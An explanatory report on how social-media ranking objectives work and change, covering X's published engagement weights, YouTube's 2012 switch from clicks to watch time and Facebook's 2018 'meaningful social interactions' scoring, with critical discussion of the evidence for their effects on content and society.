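# Step changes in recommender ranking objectives and their social effects

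## What does a ranking objective do, and what would count as a step change?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, from far more than anyone could look at. On Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), it fills the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. Engineers build the ranking part of the system to increase a ranking objective, which is a quantity they can measure, such as clicks, minutes watched or comments.

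Companies often adjust their ranking objectives and occasionally replace one outright. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, and Facebook moved to a points score for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked Facebook's internal documents, testified that the 2018 switch had helped content that provokes outrage. If she is right, one company's decision changed what about two billion people read, and the effects should begin around an identifiable date. Checking this requires specifying exactly what changed abruptly.

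### How a feed gets its order

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), by Facebook managers Lada, Wang and Yan, describes how the company ranks posts. When a user opens the app, the system gathers the eligible posts from that user's friends, groups and pages, usually more than a thousand. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Heavier neural networks then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each remaining post. The system combines these estimates into a single score for each post and sorts by it. A final pass breaks up runs of the same kind of content.

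The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight that sets how much the action adds to the score. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weights. X (2026) documents the same formula for its For You feed, with fifteen predicted actions. Some, such as muting, blocking and reporting, have negative weights.

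X published its working ranking weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post.

In an invented example, a model predicts that a user has a 2% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For an argument about parking, the chances are 0.8% and 0.6%. Under X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.020 and the argument scores 0.5 × 0.008 + 5 × 0.006 = 0.034, so the argument ranks first. If the reply weight were 1, the scores would be 0.012 and 0.010, and the photo would rank first with the same posts and the same user.

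The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Some readers of X's code missed this when they divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR points out that reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a huge multiplier to affect the score. In the example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report would lower the parking argument's score by 0.0234, enough to drop it below the photo.

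### Proxy and target

Platforms rank posts by engagement (any recorded action such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent) because it gives them feedback on every post. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, gives this standard explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company may want revenue, or happy users who come back, but neither goal helps a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a target that is harder to measure.

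People disagree about what the target is. Narayanan treats engagement as a proxy for the company's own goals, including revenue. Lada and colleagues say the target is "long-term value" to the user, which Facebook checks by surveying people on whether a post was worth their time. User satisfaction could itself mean either enjoying an item or judging afterwards that the time was well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations for what people actually choose with recommendations for what they would ideally choose. The results suggest that someone offered a sensational article, rather than one they would ideally choose, is more likely to read it and enjoys it more, but afterwards thinks the time was less well spent and is less willing to pay for the service.

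Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a goal. A click had been decent evidence that someone wanted a video, but while YouTube ranked by click-through rate, uploaders learned to get clicks without offering anything else, and clickbait thumbnails spread.

Two processes produce this result at different speeds. From the first day, the ranking selects existing posts for which the proxy and the target diverge. Producers then make more of whatever ranks highly, which may take months or years.

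### Engagement and what people say they want

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best summary of what the industry knows about how far proxy and target diverge in ordinary operation. It reports on a workshop of 18 experts, with seven large platforms represented. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. Many also reported that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, especially in political and health content. Platforms never rank by engagement alone, however, and the pattern has exceptions. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts than users with the ranked feed, probably because the ranked feed also included quality filters.

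Outside audits support this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts the person followed, mixed them, and asked the person about each one. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and hostility towards the other political side than the latest ones did, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. The ranked tweets also made readers report more of every emotion on the questionnaire, including happiness. The researchers had not expected the increase in negative emotions. Sorting the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but may have favoured posts that agreed with users' own views.

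In the newest audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in the posts that reached them in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their own values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match). The values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

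Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply to what they don't, and that X gave predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of likes. This is plausible but thinly supported. The data on participants' own behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so that part of the argument rests on perhaps 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The explanation also faces a conceptual concern that *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) raises about its own tool for re-sorting feeds. The values people hold may not be the values they want to see in a feed, and someone who values duty, for example, may use X for jokes.

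Still, the evidence for the gap is good enough to use. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, finds it again and suggests that platforms keep using engagement measures because they suit their business.

### Four things that can change

A news story that a platform "now optimises for" something can refer to several different events.

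One kind of change is to the goal by which the company judges its staff, for instance from total visits to interactions between friends. An executive can announce a new goal in an afternoon, but the feed stays the same until teams ship changes that serve it, so the ranking can change slowly even when the goal changes suddenly.

The weights can also change, at any speed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan observed that Twitter stored its weights apart from the rest of the code because staff changed them so often. X's record since July 2026 includes both kinds of change. In a post on X quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the algorithm no longer favoured replies as it once had. Bier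 said that in July X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. According to JOPR's reading of the code, X adds a bonus of 15 to the usual 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large, not fifteen. Bier's post, as quoted, gives no data for the fall in ragebait.

The penalty for a predicted "not interested" changed more gradually. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the public code, lists it at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The penalty grew by 29% but shrank relative to the weight on a like, which Mick puts at 0.708 by December, up from the 0.5 that JOPR found in August. Measured in likes, it fell from about 86 to about 79. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so tracking a single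 weight can give the wrong direction of change.

A better prediction model can also change the ranking while the weights stay fixed. For example, a model that predicts more accurately who will reply will find more posts that provoke replies. An engineering team can swap one model for another overnight, as X did when it replaced hand-built features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Predictions also drift without any change to the code, since models learn from users' changing behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university write-up of the Epstein study, states that feeds drift further from users' values as the algorithm gets smarter. The study can't confirm this, because it examined one ranking system at one point in time and did not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

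Finally, the product around the feed can change. Neither Facebook nor Twitter had a reshare button at first, and adding one let posts travel from stranger to stranger whatever the ranking weights were. Over two decades, the industry has gradually moved from showing people posts by accounts they follow towards recommending posts by strangers.

### What a company's own tests can detect

Before a change reaches everyone, platforms usually run an A/B test. They give the new version to a random sample of users and compare them with users on the old one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests used to decide on a launch typically run for one to two weeks. After the launch, a company may keep a holdout group on the old version for six to twelve months to measure the change's longer-term effects.

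A ranking change can have opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term, so a company that relies only on launch tests can make the wrong choice. Facebook once removed several quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, these users were slightly more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's level.

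Neither design measures effects on society well, because both assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a new ranking persuades newspapers to write angrier headlines, the holdout group reads those headlines too, so the comparison misses the effect. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calls this kind of measurement "impossible even in theory". That is fair for tests that randomise individual users, but too strong for research in general, which can compare countries or districts with different exposure. The workshop participants reported that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An effect of 0.05 would move a person in the middle of a line of 100 by about two places. The participants warn against reading this as proof of no effect, partly because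 publishers respond to ranking in ways the experiments miss.

### Measuring steps and pressure

A step change is a change that is large against ordinary variation and happens within a short, datable window. To make that measurable, pick a window in advance, say four weeks, and compute:

step size = (average after − average before) ÷ usual variation

Usual variation here means the standard deviation of the same before-and-after difference across many ordinary periods. Three of these standard deviations would be a reasonable threshold, though any threshold is a convention. The choice of window matters more, because a two-month rollout looks gradual on a daily chart and abrupt on a yearly one. A researcher who picks the window after seeing the data can therefore find a step almost anywhere.

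We can measure a change in the objective itself by scoring the same set of posts under the old and new formulas and counting how many of each user's top twenty posts differ. This is better than comparing raw weights, which is inadequate, as the "not interested" penalty shows.

Proxy pressure is how strongly ranking rewards content for scoring well on the proxy, whether or not it serves the target. One could estimate it from a sample of posts:

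log(reach) = a + b × proxy + c × target

Here reach is the number of people who see a post, the proxy is the post's predicted engagement, and the target is a rating from users who saw it. The coefficient b, the proxy pressure, is the extra reach that goes with higher predicted engagement among posts that users rate equally. The prediction must be made before the post is widely shown, because reach itself produces likes. The ratings are the weak point, because answers shift with the wording of the question and, at one platform in the workshop, predicted survey answers correlated only about 0.2 with real ones. Platforms could estimate b despite these problems, though outsiders mostly can't.

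Any of the four changes can move b. Replacing an objective lowers the pressure on the old proxy and raises it on the new one, so a dramatic switch may leave the total roughly unchanged. Pressure on society also depends on how much time people spend in feeds, which can grow for years while b stays constant.

### Three different jumps

"The algorithm changed and society changed with it" bundles together three claims: that the objective jumped, that the content jumped, and that society jumped.

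Documents or code can show whether the objective changed abruptly, but they reveal little about how much the content of the feed changed. If the same posts attract both likes and comments, moving weight from one to the other barely reorders the feed. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan notes that their reach could have grown by less or more than that. The effect can also be disproportionate. In a simulation in the Knight essay, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly affected its spread, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. A minor adjustment to the objective might therefore change content abruptly, while a well-known overhaul might not.

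Researchers can show that content changed abruptly only if they have samples of feeds or posts from before and after the ranking change. It also matters whether the ranking selected different posts from the same supply or producers began making different posts, because only the first can cause a jump on the same day.

Social effects are even further removed from a ranking change. Attitudes form over years of reading, so a sudden change in the feed could alter how fast they shift without causing a visible jump. Public opinion also jumps because of events such as elections and wars, and some of these will fall near a ranking change by chance. Matching dates are therefore weak evidence that the ranking change caused a jump. A good study must show that people, parties or places less exposed to the change also shifted less.

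## What happened when YouTube switched from clicks to watch time?

YouTube's 2012 switch has an unusually clear date. The company announced the first part about a week ahead, and daily views fell when it took effect. Its blog posts document the new objective well, but the only evidence on what people watched afterwards is a few company figures, and most accounts of how creators responded are anecdotal.

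### Ranking by clicks

Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team valued video views above everything else. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalled that when engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, views shot up, but people hopped from video to video instead of finishing them. Someone looking for a boxing match might click on a picture of a knockout punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. Every failed attempt counted as a view, so a viewer who needed five clicks to find the footage added more views than one who found it straight away.

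From the second half of 2011, women known as "reply girls" posted short, often irrelevant video replies to popular videos, with their cleavage in the thumbnail (the small still image that viewers click on). Ribes (2020), in *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?*, explains that this worked because YouTube, to encourage interaction, gave video replies more prominence than written comments and listed them beside the videos they answered. Visits and comments both raised a video's rank, even when the comments were complaints. According to Eördögh, in *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay*, other YouTubers estimated that Megan Lee Heart, the most successful of the group, made $10,000 to $40,000 a month at the peak.

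Ribes presents the switch as YouTube's answer to the reply girls. Goodrow denied this in a 2012 radio interview with WNYC Studios, saying the switch was a broader change that the team had been working on since the previous year. Goodrow's version is more plausible because users' protests against the reply girls peaked in February 2012, which would have left YouTube only a few weeks to design and test a new ranking for the whole site.

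### A switch in several parts

On 9 March 2012, YouTube told creators in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that time watched would become more important "starting next week". The change applied to the suggestions beside the player and on the homepage. Clicks would still count, but engagement would be the "leading indicator". Goodrow dates the launch to 15 March.

YouTube explained the change in full in an August post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It admitted that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. It also specified that the system now favoured videos that increased a person's total viewing on YouTube, including whatever they watched next. A two-minute video that led to half an hour of further viewing could therefore rank above a ten-minute video after which people left.

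The post gave commercial reasons for the switch as well as the benefit to viewers. Households still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and more viewing meant more advertising revenue for the company and its creators. Because watch time was a proxy for both revenue and satisfaction from the start, it is hard to say which the switch was meant to serve.

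YouTube extended the change to search in October 2012. Its creator blog index for that month lists new watch-time statistics for creators on the 11th and the search change on the 12th (YouTube, 2012). YouTube wrote that it had "started adjusting" search results to reward videos that kept people watching, and that experiments had shown "less clicking, more watching". The company's posts place the search change seven months after the March launch, although Business Insider's account includes search in that launch. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported the sequence correctly at the time.

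YouTube was changing more than its ranking. It had recently redesigned the site and labelled the reply girls' videos as spam. According to The Ringer (2026), 2012 was also the year creators became able to upload their own thumbnails, which YouTube had previously picked from the video more or less at random. Comparing YouTube in 2011 with YouTube in 2013 therefore measures several changes at once.

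### Two famous numbers

Goodrow told Business Insider that views fell by about 20% in one day. YouTube later repeated the figure in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, its official account of how the ranking works. Both statements come from the company, which has not published the underlying data, so outsiders can't compare the drop with normal day-to-day variation. Goodrow's description of the alarm inside the company ("Everybody was going to have a heart attack!") suggests that the drop was far outside the normal range.

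The fall in views is good evidence that the ranking suddenly began selecting different videos. Creators could not have remade their videos overnight, so the fall must have come from YouTube showing people different videos from the same supply. It does not show that viewers were worse off. If a boxing fan now finds the footage with one click instead of five, YouTube records four fewer views and the fan is better off. Goodrow reported that the number of visitors held steady and that watch time rose significantly. In August the company wrote that watch time had gone up immediately and kept rising, but gave no figure.

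The second number is much weaker evidence. Business Insider, crediting Adweek, reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. Ten of those twelve months came before the switch. The increase also seems too large to be an effect of the ranking change. If views fell 20% and total viewing time stayed the same, the average view would be only a quarter longer. For the average to quadruple with 20% fewer views, total viewing time would have to more than triple.

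The four-minute figure also conflicts with YouTube's other figures from 2012. The company reported 4 billion views a day and over 4 billion hours of viewing a month, which works out to about two minutes per view, or two and a half if the view count predates the 20% fall. Perhaps the four-minute figure measured something else, such as viewing on some part of the site. It is not a sound estimate of the switch's effect.

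Business Insider also reported that watch time grew by 50% each year after 2012. That roughly matches the totals in the press, which rose from about 130 million hours a day in August 2012 to more than 300 million in late 2014. But this growth includes the effect of new users and new videos, and nobody has published what it would have been under the old ranking.

### What creators did next

Some creators lost their income. Goodrow remembered a caller who had quit a job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. Eördögh reported in *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* that the reply girls mostly stopped in March, and that Alejandra Gaitan, who had started the trend, told viewers she would keep going for two weeks to test the new system.

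Later that year some of them came back after finding that they could still get into the related videos by manipulating tags, the keywords that describe a video's topic. Heart uploaded 19 videos in 24 hours to a new channel, each under two minutes long, and the channel passed 766,000 views in little more than a week. Changing the objective had weakened one way of gaming the ranking, but uploaders could still abuse the part of the system that matched videos by topic.

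By August, YouTube had heard from other creators who were changing the length of their videos. Some were making them shorter, hoping that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others were making them longer to collect more minutes. The company advised against both. In March it had told creators that it didn't matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour. These reports are anecdotal, but useful because they date from the time. They show that creators reacted within five months, in opposite directions, to an objective they only partly understood.

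The industry's later advice was less divided. Ribes cites Matt Gielen, a YouTube consultant who in 2017 recommended publishing videos of 10 to 13 minutes, preferably daily. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) describes the watch-time years as good for some gamers, such as PewDiePie, but best overall for media companies with the resources to publish long videos every day. The article gives no data for this.

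Ribes's study comes closest to measuring what happened. It covers 3,376 videos that 25 independent animation channels published between 2006 and 2018. The average video length rose from 45 seconds in 2010 to 3 minutes in 2012 and 9 minutes 58 seconds in 2018. Output per channel rose from about 9 videos in 2011 to about 33 in 2012. Hand-drawn animation is slow, so to fill the extra time the animators simplified their characters, dropped shadows and backgrounds, recorded animations inside video games, and made tutorials and question-and-answer videos with hardly any animation.

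Ribes's description of the change in style is convincing, but the study can't establish how much of it the ranking caused. Only three of the channels published anything in 2011, against seven in 2012, so the jump in 2012 may just reflect which channels were added. Ribes took the channels from a 2019 list of popular ones, which leaves out every animator who gave up. The study also has no comparison group. According to Ribes, YouTube began paying only for videos longer than a minute in 2014, and the share of shorter videos in the sample fell from 13% that year to 3% in 2018. Most of the growth in video length came after 2012, which looks more like adaptation over several years than a sudden response.

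Broader samples don't show whether the switch made videos longer. *Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing* (2007) crawled YouTube and found that more than a fifth of videos lasted under a minute. Many others ran just under ten minutes, then the upload limit for most users, and some people split longer videos into parts to get around it. *Characterizing Internet Video for Large-scale Active Measurements* (2014) found an average length of 441 seconds and a median of 181 in a sample from 2013, when some users could upload ten-hour videos. The two projects sampled differently, and a higher limit would have lengthened videos under any ranking.

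No study isolates the effect of the switch on video length or on how often creators upload. For pacing within videos, there isn't even a before-and-after count like Ribes's. A better test might be possible because YouTube made the switch in stages. Channels that got most of their views from related videos were affected in March, while channels that people found mainly through search were less exposed until October. If the ranking drove the change in content, the first group should have changed earlier. YouTube has the traffic records to check this.

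### The same objective with a stronger optimiser

In 2016 Paul Covington and two colleagues at Google described the neural networks that by then chose YouTube's recommendations. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of their work with long quotations, describes two stages. One network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. A second scores each candidate by its predicted watch time if YouTube shows it to the user.

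The second network uses a neat trick. It starts from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone will click. Each past occasion on which YouTube showed someone a video is a training example. Unclicked examples get a weight of 1, and clicked examples get a weight equal to the seconds watched. The model then learns the odds of a click, meaning the weighted clicks divided by the non-clicks:

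odds = (total seconds watched) ÷ (times shown − times clicked)

The true average watch time per showing is the same total divided by all the times shown. Since people click on only a small fraction of what they see, the two are nearly equal. *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) reaches the result another way. Giving clicked examples a weight of w multiplies the ordinary odds by about w, so the output is roughly the chance of a click times the seconds watched.

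Suppose YouTube shows real fight footage 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 300 seconds each. The odds are 6,000 seconds of watch time divided by 980 showings without a click, or 6.1, compared with a true average of 6 seconds per showing. The video of the man in his living room, also shown 1,000 times, gets 100 clicks of 20 seconds each, so its odds are 2,000 ÷ 900, or 2.2, compared with a true average of 2. The fight footage therefore ranks first by expected watch time, with almost three times as much as the man's video, even though his gets five times as many clicks.

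Clicks still multiply the score under this formula, so a thumbnail that doubles clicks also doubles the score if the extra viewers watch for just as long. That fits The Ringer's report that thumbnails with exaggerated faces still work best for many creators. The formula also favors longer videos. If viewers watch half of whatever they click on, a ten-minute video gets ten times as much watch time per click as a one-minute video. YouTube pointed out in 2012 that viewers are more likely to abandon long videos, but they would have to leave very early to cancel this advantage. The company's assurance that length didn't matter was a poor guide to this part of the system, and creators who made longer videos were probably responding sensibly.

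The advance in 2016 was better prediction. The neural network predicted watch time more accurately than the earlier linear and tree-based models, and adding more and wider layers improved its predictions further. Three years later YouTube published a recommender based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this recommender controlled only which videos entered the ranking, and that the engineers judged it by the time users spent watching.

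A more accurate model finds more of the videos that people watch longest, including ones that don't satisfy them. The pressure to favor watch time over satisfaction could therefore have risen between 2012 and 2019 without a new objective. The published work doesn't measure any such increase, because it reports prediction accuracy and viewing time but not which kinds of video gained.

### Counting only the minutes people valued

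Watch time includes time that viewers don't value, such as the late nights spent on random videos that Goodrow describes in YouTube's official account. To correct for this, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime", for which it asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time only if they give four or five. Most people never answer these surveys, so a model trained on the answers predicts ratings for everyone else. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data.

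Watch time therefore counts in full if the viewer rates the video four stars, but not at all if they rate it three. This removes some of the reward for wasting people's time. But the measure is still in minutes, so among videos that people like, longer ones keep their advantage. The effect also depends heavily on how accurate the predicted ratings are. YouTube doesn't publish their accuracy, and one platform reported weak predictions at the 2024 industry workshop, which is a reason for caution.

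YouTube's shift from watch time towards satisfaction has no clear date. A company spokeswoman said the recommender had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). But that same year, Covington and colleagues described a ranking network that predicted watch time, and in 2019 engineers were still judging the reinforcement-learning system by viewing time. YouTube probably added satisfaction measures alongside watch time and gradually gave them more influence.

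Bergen and Shaw also reported two newer internal measures. One tracked all the time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. According to their unnamed sources, both already influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay, although the company had not settled how quality watch time worked. YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

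In the same article, Stanford researcher Becca Lewis raised the main objection, that people who choose to watch extreme videos tend to like them. The five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Goodrow concedes the general point, noting that some viewers are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Surveys can bring the proxy closer to what a viewer values, but they don't measure effects on anyone else. YouTube dealt with such videos separately, using human raters to train a system that has demoted borderline material in recommendations since 2019.

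### What YouTube ranks by now

YouTube says on its current help page for creators that its algorithm aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Company engineers have described how they turn the second goal into something a computer can optimise.

Until recently, YouTube combined its many predictions with a formula that engineers tuned by experiment. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula's replacement, a small neural network trained directly on a measure of long-term satisfaction. For each video, the network estimates how much satisfaction would follow a click and subtracts how much would follow if the user left the page without clicking, since people who leave often return through another part of YouTube. The system multiplies that difference by the chance that the user clicks on the video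 instead of leaving.

When the team removed the subtraction, the satisfaction credited to suggestions on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The page's gain came at the expense of the rest of the site. The team also found that fixed weights did not guarantee a stable balance between objectives. Changing the network's architecture could shift a secondary objective by 13% while the weights stayed fixed, but the same change shifted it by 1.5% when the weights adjusted automatically.

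The first version raised the satisfaction measure by 0.21% over the old formula, and a later refinement added 0.66%. The measure tries to predict long-term results, but those tests lasted about a week.

Valued watch time is still in use. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes training YouTube's models to predict combinations of actions, such as both saving and sharing a video, as well as each action separately. The resulting launches raised valued watch time across the site by 0.05% to 0.19%. The largest gain came from a change to notifications that also cut the number sent by 7%. YouTube's engineers regard gains of this size as worthwhile in a mature system with billions of users. They are too small for outsiders to notice, unlike the March 2012 change, which was obvious to anyone who followed view counts.

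Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, gave the company's fullest recent explanation of its ranking objective in an interview it published on 1 September 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he described the objective as long-term value to the user and said that no single metric captures it. Each signal's importance varies from person to person and from moment to moment. For example, time spent may count for more on a television, and a like may count for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. Beaupré also said that the company does not treat every minute as well spent, since someone may stay to the end for a payoff that never comes.

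If that is accurate, YouTube no longer has one set of weights that an outsider could compare before and after a change. Creators have to infer changes from their own statistics. In late 2025, according to Tubefilter, strategists noticed that Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) more than 30 days old had suddenly lost views on dozens of channels in September. They concluded that the ranking had begun to favour newer uploads, though YouTube had not announced a change.

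Beaupré also rejected the idea that YouTube pushes long videos, saying that people who watch on televisions want longer videos and the system follows them. PPC Land points out that YouTube offered no data for this and that YouTube's changes to the home feed had altered how much space long videos got. Demand and ranking are hard to separate because each has shaped the other for fourteen years. Watch time is still part of the advice that YouTube's tools give creators. When creators test alternative titles for a video, a feature YouTube added in December 2025, the winner is the title with the most watch time per impression, the quantity that the 2016 network estimated.

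## What did Facebook change in January 2018, and why?

More is public about Facebook's 2018 change than about YouTube's switch to watch time, because Frances Haugen copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The documents show how many points Facebook gave each kind of interaction and how staff chose the numbers. Outsiders still have only some of them. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but left out two of the company's notes on the new metric because they contained sensitive information. For several details, readers depend on what journalists chose to quote.

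### The public motive and the internal one

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

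Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content, so publishers and businesses could expect to reach fewer people. His examples of posts that would do well included a friend asking for advice and a news article "prompting lots of discussion". He ruled out "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but didn't distinguish friendly discussions from hostile ones.

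Facebook staff also had an internal reason for the change: engagement was falling, and they feared that users might eventually leave altogether. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, their Wall Street Journal article on the leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people write about their own lives, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline.

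A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out" its cause, though they came to think that the growth of video and other professional content was probably part of it. In a May 2018 slideshow, which Cameron and colleagues published, an employee argued that ranking itself was to blame. In a chronological feed, a friend's dull posts are a nuisance. Good ranking hides them, so people accept friends they barely care about, which the employee thought discouraged personal sharing. If this is right, Facebook was using ranking to fix a problem that ranking had helped to cause, but colleagues disagreed with the employee in the comments.

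The two motives are compatible up to a point. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, well-being is good for business in the long run. But the motives conflict when an interaction, such as a long argument with a stranger, keeps people active without doing them any good.

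Facebook later gave further reasons for the change. Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook executives described it at a June 2018 meeting as a way to counter misinformation. According to the legal and policy site Just Security, the company told investors in 2021 that the change was partly an attempt to reduce divisive content. Mosseri's announcement mentions neither aim, so these later explanations are weak evidence of what Facebook intended at the time.

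### Choosing the numbers in a little over a month

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a working metric by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, quotes an internal note of 21 December that explains how staff decided, in "a little over one month", what a like or a comment should be worth.

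Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supported giving more weight to interactions between people who were close. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's friends.

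The team also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From these it estimated how many additional posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. By this logic, a comment deserves 30 times the weight of a like if it leads the recipient to write 30 times as many additional posts. That is a sensible way to address the decline in original posts, but it doesn't show whether the comment improved anyone's life, so the experiments served the internal motive more directly than the public one.

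For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction, online or off. Respondents described the meaningful ones as having an emotional, informational or practical impact. A count of likes and comments doesn't directly measure impact, so Facebook had to infer it from the type of action and the relationship between the people.

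Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's research looked quite limited, because the December note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. This is a serious gap because someone may value comments from friends in general and still hate a particular comment, and a survey about types of feedback can't separate the two.

Before the launch, Facebook tested the scale three times at different strengths on a subset of users. A spokeswoman said this was standard practice. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change like this needed "thousands of different ways of testing it", partly because people use Facebook differently in different countries. In Myanmar, for example, people used it more as a news service than as a network of friends. More tests on subsets of users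 would still not have shown how publishers would respond.

### What each interaction was worth

The December note labels its scale as final for the first half of 2018. Metz gives most of the same point values as Hagey and Horwitz but differs from them on the points for events.

| Action | Points in Metz | Points in Hagey and Horwitz |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 |
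| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply to an invite, 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

Metz's figure for events is probably the launch value, because it comes from the note that calls the scale final. Other accounts vary too. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a secondary summary, gives text comments 15 to 30 points as of January 2018. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* dates the fivefold weight for reactions to 2017, perhaps because Facebook settled the scale that December. Despite these differences, a substantial comment counted for far more than a like on the scale.

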